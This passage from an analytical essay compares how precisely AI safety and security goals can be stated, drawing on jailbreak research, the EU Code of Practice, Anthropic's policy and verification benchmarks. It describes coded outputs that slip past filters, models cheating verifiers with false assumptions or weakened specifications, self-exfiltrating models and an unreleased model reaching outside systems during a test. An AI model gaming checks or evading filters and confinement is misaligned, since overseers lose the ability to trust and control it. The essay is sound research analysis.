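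Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) partly defend the pixel limit in *Position*. They say that it let researchers compare methods numerically, and that resisting attacks within it is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. The claim of necessity is fair, since an attacker who is free to do anything can also make small changes.

This goal is exact but has been hard to meet. Rando and colleagues say that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved. Progress has also been hard to measure. One altered picture is enough to show that an attack works, but showing that none exists requires ruling out every change within the limit, and no efficient general method for this is known. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later tests found weaker than their inventors had reported.

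### Harmful answers

For chatbots, the most familiar security goal is to resist jailbreaks. Researchers usually count a jailbreak as successful if it gets the model to produce harmful output. This is a security goal because an attacker is trying to defeat a protection, but its definition relies on the word "harmful", which is also what makes safety goals for chatbots so hard to state.

According to Rando and colleagues, early studies dealt with this by searching the chatbot's answers for particular strings of words, while later ones mostly ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues object that this is circular, since the judge has no formal definition of harm either. Many judges also count every answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it contains nothing dangerous. A developer who filters a chatbot's answers with a model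 similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score, because the filter and the judge overlook the same cases.

Asking people instead of models doesn't solve the problem, because someone who isn't an expert may be unable to tell whether a chatbot's instructions for building a bomb would work.

It is also unclear what the attacker should be allowed to do. In image classification, it makes sense to limit how much the attacker can change a picture, because a large change can alter the correct label. If the attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog and the model answers "dog", the model has made no mistake. But a chatbot is never supposed to give a harmful answer, whatever the input, so there is no original input that the attacker has to stay close to. Researchers therefore tend to allow any input, and some also let the attacker retrain the model.

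If attackers may use any input, some successful attacks are trivial. For example, a user could type out a harmful passage and ask the chatbot to repeat it. The output would be harmful, but the user would learn nothing new. Rando and colleagues see no clear standard for excluding such cases.

#### The guardrail as a game

Qi and colleagues describe the contest between attackers and defenders of a guardrail as a "self-contained security game", which researchers can study separately from any harm that follows. Jailbroken answers from today's models may do little harm, but people who have learned to protect guardrails will be better prepared for models that could do more. Security researchers often use abstractions like this. The encryption game, for example, is the same whatever the message contains.

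A self-contained game needs a definition of winning that doesn't mention harm. Suppose a developer gives a chatbot a random password and forbids it to reveal the password to anyone. A tester can search each answer for the password without considering what harm a leak would cause. But the search would miss a leak if the chatbot spelled the password backwards or gave it in a code that the attacker had proposed, and the attacker could still work out the password.

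Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. Let P be the set of texts that a company permits. A filter f then works as follows:

f(x) = x if x is in P, and otherwise some other text in P, such as a refusal

The company can define P by a *syntactic* rule, which refers to the characters in the text, or a *semantic* rule, which refers to its meaning. "No word from this list of slurs" is a syntactic rule that a program can check, while "No instructions for illegal activities" is a semantic rule.

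To illustrate the theorem, suppose a chatbot can produce only four texts. A and B are permitted, while C and D are forbidden because of what they mean. A user has arranged with the chatbot that it will write A to convey C and B to convey D. A filter that sees only the output can't detect this arrangement, so to be sure of stopping the forbidden meanings, it has to block A and B as well. The filter can therefore permit everything or block everything, but it can't enforce any semantic rule in between.

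A second result concerns answers that contain computer programs. Glukhov and colleagues apply Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether its behaviour is permitted. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but point out that malicious software is difficult to recognise in practice too.

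The theorem about codes applies to texts of limited length, but it assumes a chatbot that can carry out any coding scheme correctly. Glukhov and colleagues say existing models might not manage this without extra software. The theorem also sets a very strict standard, by which nobody could enforce a ban on threatening postcards, because any postcard might be in code. A company usually sees the user's request as well as the answer, and can refuse some requests for coded answers. A filter that stops most plain-language instructions for making poison is useful even if some others get through.

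The argument does establish that the harm in a text can depend on what its reader knows. Two users could receive the same sentence, but only the one who knew the code would find a forbidden message in it. Glukhov and colleagues add that a user could collect several harmless answers in separate conversations and combine them into something harmful. In that case, even judging every single answer correctly wouldn't show whether the company had prevented harm.

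They conclude that companies should control access and monitor users, as security engineers do with other problems they can't fully solve. This would partly replace a vague goal with a precise one. A computer can enforce a rule such as "Only staff of these twelve laboratories may use this model" without checking what the model writes. Somebody still has to choose the laboratories, presumably by considering what their staff might do with the answers.

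#### Exact substitutes for harm

Rando and colleagues are more pessimistic than Qi and colleagues about research on guardrails, and warn that another decade of work might not produce meaningful progress. Some researchers have tried an exact target for attacks, such as getting the chatbot to begin its answer with "Sure, I can help you with that". A program can check for the phrase, but a chatbot might say it and then give useless advice. Even with this target, automatic methods have trouble finding good attacks, and people still find better ones by hand. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other researchers may not be able to repeat a test.

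Qi and colleagues seem right that a broken guardrail is a failure even if nobody gets hurt. But research on images shows what can go wrong when a security goal is defined without reference to real attacks. Dozens of papers adopted an exact rule about pixels before Gilmer and colleagues checked whether any real attacker would follow it. Researchers who study guardrails could avoid this problem by choosing forbidden outputs that someone has a reason to care about, such as the real passwords and customer records a company's chatbot can access. That would exclude most of what people mean by a harmful answer, but the results would apply to something a company needs to protect.

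### What the goal refers to

The draft SL5 standard contains both very exact and very vague security goals. It limits outgoing data to a specific number of bytes per second. For incoming data, it requires companies to screen for material that could corrupt a model during training or make it misbehave later. Thiergart and colleagues say that detecting such material reliably is an open research problem, and that the best available methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. In the meantime, they propose that companies hold new data in a separate area until software and people have checked it.

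Both requirements are about security and assume the same attackers. The outgoing limit concerns how much data crosses a wire, while the incoming check concerns what a text will do to a model that learns from it.

How precisely people can state a goal seems to depend more on what it refers to than on whether they call it a safety or a security goal. People can usually state a goal exactly if it concerns the state of a system, such as where a file is or who received a message, but usually not if it concerns the meaning of a text or its consequences in the world, with or without an attacker. A hospital's limit on paracetamol is a safety goal, but it resembles CaMeL's rule about recipients much more than it resembles a ban on harmful answers. The premise that security goals refer to named assets and permitted actions therefore holds for stolen weights and agents' permissions, but not for most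 jailbreaks.

This pattern has exceptions. A developer may want to prevent anyone from finding out whether a particular document was in a model's training data. This goal refers only to the system, and it was clear enough when a model learned from a fixed collection of labelled photographs. But language models learn from much of the internet, and Rando and colleagues point out that similar or identical passages can appear there in many places. Suppose the training data did not include a private letter itself, but did include three news articles that quoted most of it. People who knew exactly which files the developer used could still disagree about whether the letter counted as part of the training data.

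## How regulators and developers word the two kinds of requirement

Researchers can choose goals that suit their experiments, but regulators have to write requirements for whatever companies build, and someone later has to decide whether a company has met them. If security goals are easier to state exactly than safety goals, security requirements should be worded more precisely.

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets both security and safety requirements for the same models. The Code is a voluntary guide to the EU's AI Act. The chapter applies to models powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", which roughly means risk that could spread widely and harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so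 far of how the EU expects companies to test and secure such models.

### The EU's security clauses

A company that signs the Code must write down a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. According to the glossary, the outsiders are roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no access to the company.

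The Code lists disgruntled employees, accidental leaks and AI models that copy themselves out of the company's control as "insider threats". This settles how to classify escaping models, which was hard to do by either intent or direction.

An appendix sets out 25 objectives, each with measures for achieving it. To account for every copy of a model's weights, the company must keep a register of all the devices and places where it stores them. It must encrypt the weights with at least 256-bit security when it moves them, and check at least every six months which people and programs may use them. An auditor could ask for the register, pick a server at random and see whether it is listed. An unlisted copy would be much harder to find, because the auditor would have to search machines that nobody had told her about.

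Some of the measures are less exact. Five of the 25 include the words "as appropriate", and the one on red-teaming, in which testers play the attackers, requires it to be "frequent". Another is to check training data for signs of tampering, but it doesn't specify how thorough the check should be.

A company may also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. For example, the Code requires alerts when someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage, and the objective is to prevent unauthorised copying. If the company proposes a different method, the auditor has to judge whether it prevents unauthorised copying, not just check that the alerts work. A thief might know a way around the new method that the auditor doesn't.

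The whole list is meant to make the risks from theft and unauthorised access "acceptable". The safety clauses are meant to do the same for risks in general, so the Code's overall security goal is no more precise than its overall safety goal.

### The EU's safety clauses

Under the Code, a company may go ahead with a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. The company writes its own test for this, normally by defining tiers for each risk based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model has not yet reached.

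Suppose a company defines two tiers for biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it scores 60% on a set of questions about laboratory problems, and the second if it helps untrained people complete a difficult procedure. An auditor can check that the tiers exist and that the company ran the tests, but she can't use the Code to check whether 60% is a sensible threshold. The company has to justify that threshold and leave a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk".

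Companies must estimate how likely each harm is and how bad it would be, but they can give these estimates as ranges of percentages and euros or as a word such as "moderate". One company could describe a risk as "moderate" and another could describe the same risk as "1–5%", and both would comply.

The Code also requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust" against jailbreaks and similar attacks. It gives eight examples, including filters on a model's answers and gradual release to more users, but none is compulsory. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice or something more advanced. It defines best practice as what the companies that make such models accept as best, so an auditor judging whether a measure is "appropriate" has to rely partly on what the companies she is auditing accept.

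| Subject | What an auditor could check | What she would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Whether the company has specified them | Whether its defences would stop them |
| Copies of the weights | Whether the register matches the known machines | Whether there is a copy nobody has listed |
| Access to the weights | Whether the company reviewed it in the past six months | Whether each person really needs it |
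| Acceptable risk | Whether the tiers are measurable and the tests took place | Whether a model below the line is safe enough |
| Safeguards | Whether the company tested them against jailbreaks | How much robustness is sufficient |

Some of the safety clauses are as exact as anything in the security appendix, but they are mostly reporting and timing requirements, which a company could meet even if its model were dangerous. A company must report serious harm to someone's health within 15 days of learning that its model was involved. Its report on a model must include at least five random samples from each relevant test. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most tests.

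One exception lets a company skip some of the work if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one whose risks it has good reason to think acceptable. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on every relevant benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. The benchmarks measure capability, so a low score counts in the model's favour. This gives a nearly mechanical test of relative safety without a definition of harm. However, it only works for models that are no more capable than their predecessors, which are not the ones people worry about most.

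### Anthropic's policy

Companies have their own frameworks for serious risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares these frameworks and reports that they aim, much as the Code does, to keep risk "at an acceptable level".

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* briefly states goals for security, safeguards and alignment. The security goal is to prevent theft, sabotage or manipulation of the company's models. The safeguards goal is to prevent dangerous use of the models, and the alignment goal is that the models don't cause harm on their own and consistently follow the company's constitution. These statements fit the premise that security goals refer to assets and permitted actions while safety goals refer to harm. The security goal specifies an asset and three things that people may not do to it, while the other two goals depend on what counts as dangerous or harmful.

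The contrast is weaker in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026). The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. Most of the recommendations call for a developer to make a "strong argument". For example, if a model could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, the developer should argue that small groups won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument has to cover both people who use the product and people who steal the model's weights, so the same standard applies to a safety goal and a security goal.

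For more dangerous models, the policy does set a standard for security, which should be "roughly in line with" SL4, the level at which RAND expects a company to stop most standard operations by leading state hackers. An auditor could start from RAND's list of measures. But Anthropic adds that the right level depends on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by credible safety rules, so someone would have to decide which countries and companies to leave out.

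Misalignment has no similar measure. A developer should argue that its AI systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. The policy lists some evidence that might help, such as monitoring, code review and tests of whether a model can carry out sabotage unnoticed. To judge the claim, a reviewer would need some idea of how likely a catastrophe would be without the sabotage.

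#### From lists to arguments

Earlier versions of the policy were more precise. They defined "AI Safety Levels" with lists of required controls, and one version specified how much computing power testers should use to draw out a model's abilities. Anthropic removed that figure in 2024. It now considers a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to specify the kind of argument a developer must make.

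Safety cases, like the one Zhao imagined for a self-driving car, have a long history, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces to safety-critical industries. A reviewer can check that each claim in a safety case has evidence and that the assumptions are explicit, but must still judge whether the evidence is good enough. Anthropic acknowledges this, warning that developers' ideas of good risk assessment may differ greatly. It would like third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

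Precise wording lets readers see when a company weakens a requirement, and Anthropic gave up that advantage with this change. In May 2025 the company had narrowed the group of attackers that one of its security levels had to stop. The previous version left out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the revised version left out all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that the few employees able to steal a model made little difference to the risks in question. Whether or not that was right, anyone who compared the two versions could see which attackers the company no longer promised to stop. A company that has promised a "strong argument" can lower its standard without changing the policy's wording. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives the exact text of the new policy less weight than he normally would, because its basic design principle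 is flexibility.

Anthropic has tried to make one safety threshold more exact. It concerns AI that automates AI research, and a model can cross it in either of two ways:

- The model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five.
- AI progress becomes twice as fast, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

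The policy explains "twice as fast" with an example. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve by a factor of 3 in a year, together they give a factor of 9. Twice the rate means two years' progress in one, or

9 × 9 = 81

Anthropic admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", though it sounds exact, and revised it in April and again in July. One problem was whether to count cases where AI tools sped up research while something else slowed it down, leaving overall progress unchanged. Anthropic decided not to. It also has to decide how much of any acceleration is due to automation, which requires knowing how fast progress would have been without AI.

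#### What reviewers look at

Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months and says it will share the full text with at least 200 employees. About once a year, an outside organisation checks whether the company followed its main procedures. According to the policy, this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

Two of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) are that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely", and that if it exists, the company is "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it. To compare such claims with experience, a reviewer would need numerical probabilities, such as those that aviation attaches to "remote" and "extremely improbable".

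Not all the company's safety goals are like this. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined (a bug bounty pays outsiders to report weaknesses). It marked the goal as completed in October. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company built an automated system and compared it with bounties run from April to September against its filters for biological weapons, to see whether the company's own findings were "more substantial in aggregate". That phrase is open to interpretation, since ten minor jailbreaks might or might not outweigh one serious one. Still, the goal specifies a comparison and a deadline without a general definition of harm.

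Meanwhile, one of the security goals was vague. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, mentions a plan for "moonshot" projects to achieve unprecedented levels of security. It is easy to check whether a project has been launched, and Anthropic had launched these by April. It is harder to check whether the resulting security is unprecedented, particularly since intelligence agencies don't publish how secure their own systems are.

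OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models accessed outside systems during a test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists tighter isolation of programs, network access and permissions first among the changes. Engineers could respond with rules about what the model may connect to, regardless of its goal.

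### What a completed checklist shows

A company could carry out all 25 of the EU's security measures, including encrypting the weights, keeping the register up to date and running background checks on its staff, and still have its weights stolen. For example, a criminal group could bribe an engineer who passed his background check last year to photograph the passwords on his colleagues' desks, then use them to take the weights. An auditor's report that the company had carried out every measure would still be accurate.

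A checklist records precisely what people did, but not whether the system is secure. To partly address this, the Code requires companies to get assurance that their measures meet the Security Goal, for example by testing their employees' integrity and hiring outsiders to attack the system. These tests can find weaknesses, but a company that passes them could still have some that they missed. RAND's benchmarks have the same limitation.

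Safety standards also use checklists where engineers can't measure the result, as IEC 61508 does for software. The EU could similarly have made its eight examples of safety measures compulsory, since "filter the training data" and "limit access to vetted users" are no harder to list than "encrypt the weights". But security engineers largely agree that encryption helps, while researchers are less sure which safety measures work or for which models. The EU's long list of security measures is therefore better evidence that people agree on how to secure models than that they have stated the goal exactly.

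### Older standards or an easier subject?

Security may have better lists because people have had more time to write them. Many of the security measures in the EU's Code are much older than today's chatbots. The Code mentions 802.1x, a 2001 standard for controlling which devices can join a network. NIST first published its large catalogue of security controls in 2005.

The UK government's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* requires developers to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems. Computer scientists have called this the principle of least privilege since the 1970s, and it applies to AI agents almost unchanged. The government's 2024 consultation on the code, *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, deliberately left out "wider issues such as safety". The government could then move quickly from a voluntary code to an international standard.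 Sotiropoulos, in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, says the code will be the basis for a standard from the European standards body ETSI.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) lists "safe" and "secure and resilient" as separate qualities of trustworthy AI. It refers readers to NIST's existing cybersecurity guidance for security, but for safety it recommends learning from fields such as transport and healthcare, which suggests that NIST had no finished guidance on AI safety.

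The NIST framework also shows that official documents sometimes specify safety more exactly than security. Its main item on evaluating security requires only that an organisation evaluate and document it, so an organisation could satisfy the item by finding and recording that its security was very poor. The corresponding item on safety requires the organisation to demonstrate that the system is safe, that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance and that the system can fail safely, although NIST lets each organisation choose its own tolerance.

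Age can't fully explain why some rules are more precise than others. The EU's rule about registering every copy of a model's weights is exact, while its rule about checking training data for tampering is vague, though both are about equally new. An engineer can say what it means for a file to be on a device, but can't yet say what a subtly poisoned text looks like. Some very old rules about harm also remain vague. Courts required people to take "reasonable care" long before computers existed, and they still decide what is reasonable case by case.

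The security lists are probably long because the field is older, but how exact each item is depends on its subject. If so, AI safety will have many more agreed measures in another thirty years, but someone will still have to decide how much risk is "acceptable".

### Who sets the thresholds

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue that the AI industry has departed from established safety practice and that the wrong people are deciding how much risk is acceptable. Early risk analyses in fields such as nuclear power helped set limits on the danger to human life that society would accept, and engineers now judge safety-critical and military systems against those limits. No democratic process has set such limits for AI. Companies and AI safety organisations have set their own thresholds instead, which Khlaaf and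 West think are skewed by talk of an arms race and speculation about human extinction. They call the result "safety revisionism", because it replaces established terms and methods with poorly defined ones.

Part of the disagreement is about two different kinds of threshold. A risk threshold limits how often harm may happen, as aviation's target does. A capability threshold specifies which model capabilities trigger extra precautions. It works like a rule that boilers above a certain pressure need a second valve. That could be a good rule, but it doesn't limit how many people boilers may injure. The EU's tiers and most of Anthropic's thresholds are mainly about capabilities.

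Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung defended this use of capability thresholds in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They agree that companies should define how much risk is acceptable and set capability thresholds accordingly. But they think companies should base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk aren't yet reliable enough. Anthropic similarly says it can't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has become dangerous or which precautions will be enough.

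The reply has a point, since a limit is of little use to someone who can't tell whether a system meets it. But it is about how to measure risk, while Khlaaf and West's main objection is about who decides how much risk is acceptable. A public body could choose the limit even if the estimates were poor, just as regulators could choose the braking figures in the rule for self-driving cars. The EU's Code leaves the choice to the company, which then has to justify it to the EU's AI Office.

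### The renamed institutes

In 2025 two governments removed "safety" from the names of their institutes for testing advanced AI. In February the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government added that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also gave the institute a new team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office.

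In June the US AI Safety Institute, which is part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre would still test models for dangers related to cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with companies. It would also assess foreign AI systems and oppose what the government considered burdensome regulation abroad.

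Critics in Britain thought the public had lost protection from more ordinary harms. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that the government had explicitly cut bias out of the AI Security Institute's work. A biased medical model is a safety problem by either of the usual definitions, but it involves no attacker, so an institute that takes "security" literally has no reason to study it.

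Neither government gave precision as a reason. Kyle's list is also not especially precise. To test whether a model helps with fraud, someone has to decide what counts as help, and a friendly letter to a pensioner may be innocent or part of a scam. The British institute did not limit its work to attackers either. Kyle said its work would not change, and in July 2025 the institute launched a fund of about £15 million for research on alignment, one of the least precisely specified goals in the field.

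## Whether greater precision is a reason to put security first

Neither of the governments that renamed their institutes argued that security goals are easier to state. Someone who wanted to use precision as a reason to put security first could argue like this:

1. If a goal is precise, researchers can measure their progress towards it.
2. If the goal is also formal, they can prove that a system meets it.
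3. If software can check the proof, AI systems can do much of the work, because nobody has to trust them.
4. Research money therefore achieves more when it goes to precise goals.
5. Security goals are more precise than safety goals.
6. Therefore, AI research should put security first.

The fifth step, that security goals are more precise than safety goals, is true of preventing the theft of model weights but not of preventing most jailbreaks. A hospital's limit on paracetamol is also a counterexample, because it is a precise safety goal. Even if security goals were always more precise, the conclusion would still depend on the other steps.

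### Measuring and proving

Researchers who study image recognition have an exact goal, but they have had trouble measuring progress towards it because ruling out every attack is much harder than finding one. People can measure progress towards a goal without defining it exactly. A hospital can count deaths after surgery without a complete definition of good care. The count leaves out pain and needless surgery, but it can still show that one surgical method is better than another.

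Engineers have been able to prove properties of programs for decades, but at great expense. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government, reports that the proof for the seL4 microkernel took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. That is between one and two lines per person per working day. Few companies would pay that much, so the argument depends heavily on whether AI systems can do the work.

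### What AI systems can prove

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, tested this on 12,504 formal specifications. "Vericoding" is their word for having an AI model write a program together with a proof that the program meets a formal specification. They contrast it with "vibe coding", where the model writes a program from a plain English description, without a proof.

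One of the tasks is to add two binary numbers. The program receives each number as a list of ones and zeros, starting with the units, so [1, 1, 0] means 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. For any two such lists u and v, the result must be another list of ones and zeros, and

value(add(u, v)) = value(u) + value(v)

This settles every case without prescribing a method. The test then goes as follows:

1. The model receives the specification, with gaps for the program and the proof.
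2. It fills in the gaps.
3. One piece of software looks for known ways of cheating, and a verifier checks the proof.
4. If either check fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again. It has five attempts at most tasks.

The best-known results of the test, 82% for Dafny, 44% for Verus and 27% for Lean, count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. Verus is a tool for verifying programs in Rust, and Lean is a language that mathematicians also use for proofs. The best single model in each language did noticeably worse:

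| Language | Solved by at least one model | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 44.3% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

Dafny and Verus hand much of the proof to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model has to choose the steps. Bursuc and colleagues think another reason models did badly in Lean is that most of their training in it was on mathematics rather than programs.

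These models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. Progress had been fast on an older test, DafnyBench, where the model gets a finished program and must supply the missing parts of the proof. In June 2024 the best model solved 68% of its 782 tasks. About a year later the best single model solved 89%, and 96% of the tasks were solved by at least one model. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses the vericoding benchmark as its main broad test, but adds another in which systems complete or repair proofs inside an existing project. This second test is closer to what a company would need, since most vericoding tasks take under 100 lines of code.

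Few of the tasks have much to do with security. Many come from programming exercises or the documentation of a mathematics library. But one group involves arithmetic on very large numbers, which encryption relies on. Of the eight groups, the models had the lowest success rate on this one in both Dafny (48%) and Verus (5%), even though they had ten attempts instead of five.

The evidence for the third step is good, but it applies to any formally specified goal. An AI system could try to prove that a car keeps a safe following distance, or that a hospital's software enforces its limit on paracetamol. So the first three steps favour both safety and security goals when they are formal, and favour security only to the extent that more of its goals are formal.

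### Checking the proof and checking the specification

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right, whether or not they trust the person who suggested it. Formal proofs are similar. Each step has to follow a fixed rule, and a small program called a kernel can check the steps one by one. ARIA calls this asymmetry between finding and checking "the foundation of the entire field", because it lets people use proofs from an AI system they don't trust.

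But suppose the owner of the problem wanted the factors of 8,057 and typed 8,051 by mistake. The multiplication would still come out right and wouldn't reveal the mistake. A kernel can't detect a mistake in a specification either, which is how the program that always returned an empty list could pass as a sorting program.

Bursuc and colleagues faced both kinds of problem. A model can cheat by inserting a false assumption, from which the verifier can derive anything. It can also replace the requirement with "true", which every program meets. Software can catch both tricks by searching for forbidden assumptions and comparing the specification with the original. But people had to read the original to find out whether it was any good. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five randomly chosen successes for each language and source of tasks. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another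 15% had specifications that an AI model had translated badly from another language. So in roughly a quarter of the inspected successes, the model had correctly proved something other than what the task was meant to require.

A weak specification can also inflate the success rate. Bursuc and colleagues report 4,006 of the Lean tasks separately because their specifications are weaker and allow more trivial solutions. At least one model solved 41.8% of those, compared with 26.8% of the other Lean tasks. The tasks differ in other ways too, but someone who looked only at the success rate could mistake weaker specifications for progress.

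Results did not improve significantly when Bursuc and colleagues added plain-English descriptions to one group of tasks, even though a description might help a model work out what a specification was for. The lack of improvement makes sense because the verifier does not use the description. A model that detected a conflict between the description and the specification would still have to satisfy the specification to pass.

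Having AI systems write the specification would not remove the difficulty, because someone would still have to check what they wrote. AI systems have also done worse when they have to write the specification too. VerifyThisBench gives a model a description in ordinary language and requires it to write the specification, the program and the proof. On this benchmark, o3-mini passed fewer than 4% of the tasks. But o3-mini dates from early 2025, and many answers on the benchmark failed because the code didn't compile, whether or not the specification had the right meaning.

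As proofs become easier to produce, people will have to spend more of their time on specifications. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan for ARIA's programme of that name, Nora Ammann writes that trust then "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore also funds tools to help people state their goals and look for cases that a specification handles badly.

### Why ARIA turned to cybersecurity

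Safeguarded AI has a budget of £59 million. Its first director was David Dalrymple, who led the work on guaranteed safe AI. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could be useful in business and in safety-critical work while a verified "gatekeeper" kept it within mathematical limits. ARIA hoped this would persuade people to run powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

The programme has since changed direction twice. In November 2025 ARIA dropped a plan to spend £18 million on machine learning and put the money into general tools for modelling and proof. It later cancelled a second round of projects on systems that combine software with physical machinery, and made cybersecurity its first application instead. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

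In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple attributed the first change to rapid progress in AI. He had come to expect that ordinary commercial models would soon have most of the abilities the £18 million was supposed to develop. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between, for example, parts of a power grid. He said he chose applications of this kind because societal change from AI might come sooner than expected, so the programme had to have an effect sooner, and because information technology provides faster feedback. He also wanted tools to help people oversee AI systems as the systems took on longer research projects.

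ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI* justifies the programme's move to cybersecurity mainly by urgency, because that is where the need is "most acute and most time-sensitive". Ammann's further reason for the new direction was that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so she thought the programme should help society withstand AI systems that run without them.

The idea that security goals are easier to specify is not among these reasons, but it appears in the call for proposals from May 2026, which offers £20 million for verified security software. ARIA describes the surface for attacks carried out purely by sending data to a computer as "bounded and, in principle, fully characterisable". If engineers can specify everything a program may do and prove that it does nothing else, an attacker who can only send it data cannot make it do anything outside that specification.

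ARIA thinks defenders can win partly because security goals can be specified precisely, but it doesn't use that precision to rank security above safety. The applications it dropped also had fairly precise goals. For example, balancing supply and demand on a power grid is a physical problem with numerical limits, many of which can be stated formally. ARIA moved to goals that it considered more urgent.

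In its call for proposals, ARIA also acknowledges that no one can specify everything. Manufacturers often describe a processor's behavior only in hundreds of pages of prose, and the ambiguities come to light when two processors behave differently. A specification may be incomplete, or a threat model may omit a real attack. ARIA therefore wants the work done in eight-week cycles. Several teams spend six weeks building and verifying software, a separate team spends a week testing the proof's assumptions by trying to break the software, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target.

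### Dougherty's narrower programme

Quinn Dougherty, who helped to build the vericoding benchmark, writes a newsletter on AI and formal verification. In late 2025 he renamed it to refer to securing AI with formal methods instead of guaranteed safe AI. He still liked the guaranteed safe AI proposal but thought it was too much like science fiction. He saw more value in obvious, fairly easy, uncontroversial work that nobody would do by default. He also thought the word "guarantee" was misleading, because proofs are only one of several layers of defence.

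Dougherty's position depends on what people can specify. He thinks formal logic is good enough to state what he wants from a simple program that takes an input and returns an output. He expects any specification of human values to have flaws, which a system strongly optimized to satisfy it would exploit, as the racing boat exploited the game's scoring. He also considers it hopeless for now to prove things about large neural networks, because the work required grows too quickly even for toy examples.

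Dougherty would therefore verify the ordinary software around an AI system. This includes strengthening infrastructure, such as remote login programs, and confining the AI system so that it could affect the outside world only by submitting code with a proof that the code meets a specification written by people. He accepts that a very capable system might still escape through something the proof doesn't cover, such as the time a computation takes.

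Confinement works best when the permitted actions are simple. "This code changes no files outside its own folder" is a good specification for an AI system that sorts data. But if the system advises patients, its code might only display messages on a screen, and proving that it does nothing else would not protect patients from harmful advice.

### What precision leaves out

A goal can be easy to measure and still matter less than one that isn't. Suppose a security goal covers 10% of the expected harm from AI, and a research programme has a 50% chance of achieving it. A safety goal covers 60% of the expected harm, and a programme that costs the same has a 10% chance of achieving it. If success removes all the harm that a goal covers, and failure removes none, the expected reductions are

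security: 10% × 50% = 5%

safety: 60% × 10% = 6%

The safety programme is the better choice, even though it is only one-fifth as likely to succeed. These numbers are made up, and small changes would reverse the result. With an 8% chance of success, for example, the safety programme would remove only 4.8% of the harm on average. Precision can affect how likely a programme is to succeed, but not how much harm its goal covers, so greater precision doesn't justify putting a programme first without an estimate of both.

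Precision might still help a funder indirectly. Funders can't easily tell an 8% chance of success from a 10% chance, particularly when experts disagree about what success would look like. A funder who gives money to the security programme will at least find out whether it worked, and can stop paying if it didn't. That is a fair reason to prefer precise goals when the expected benefits are close, but a much weaker reason when one goal covers far more of the harm.

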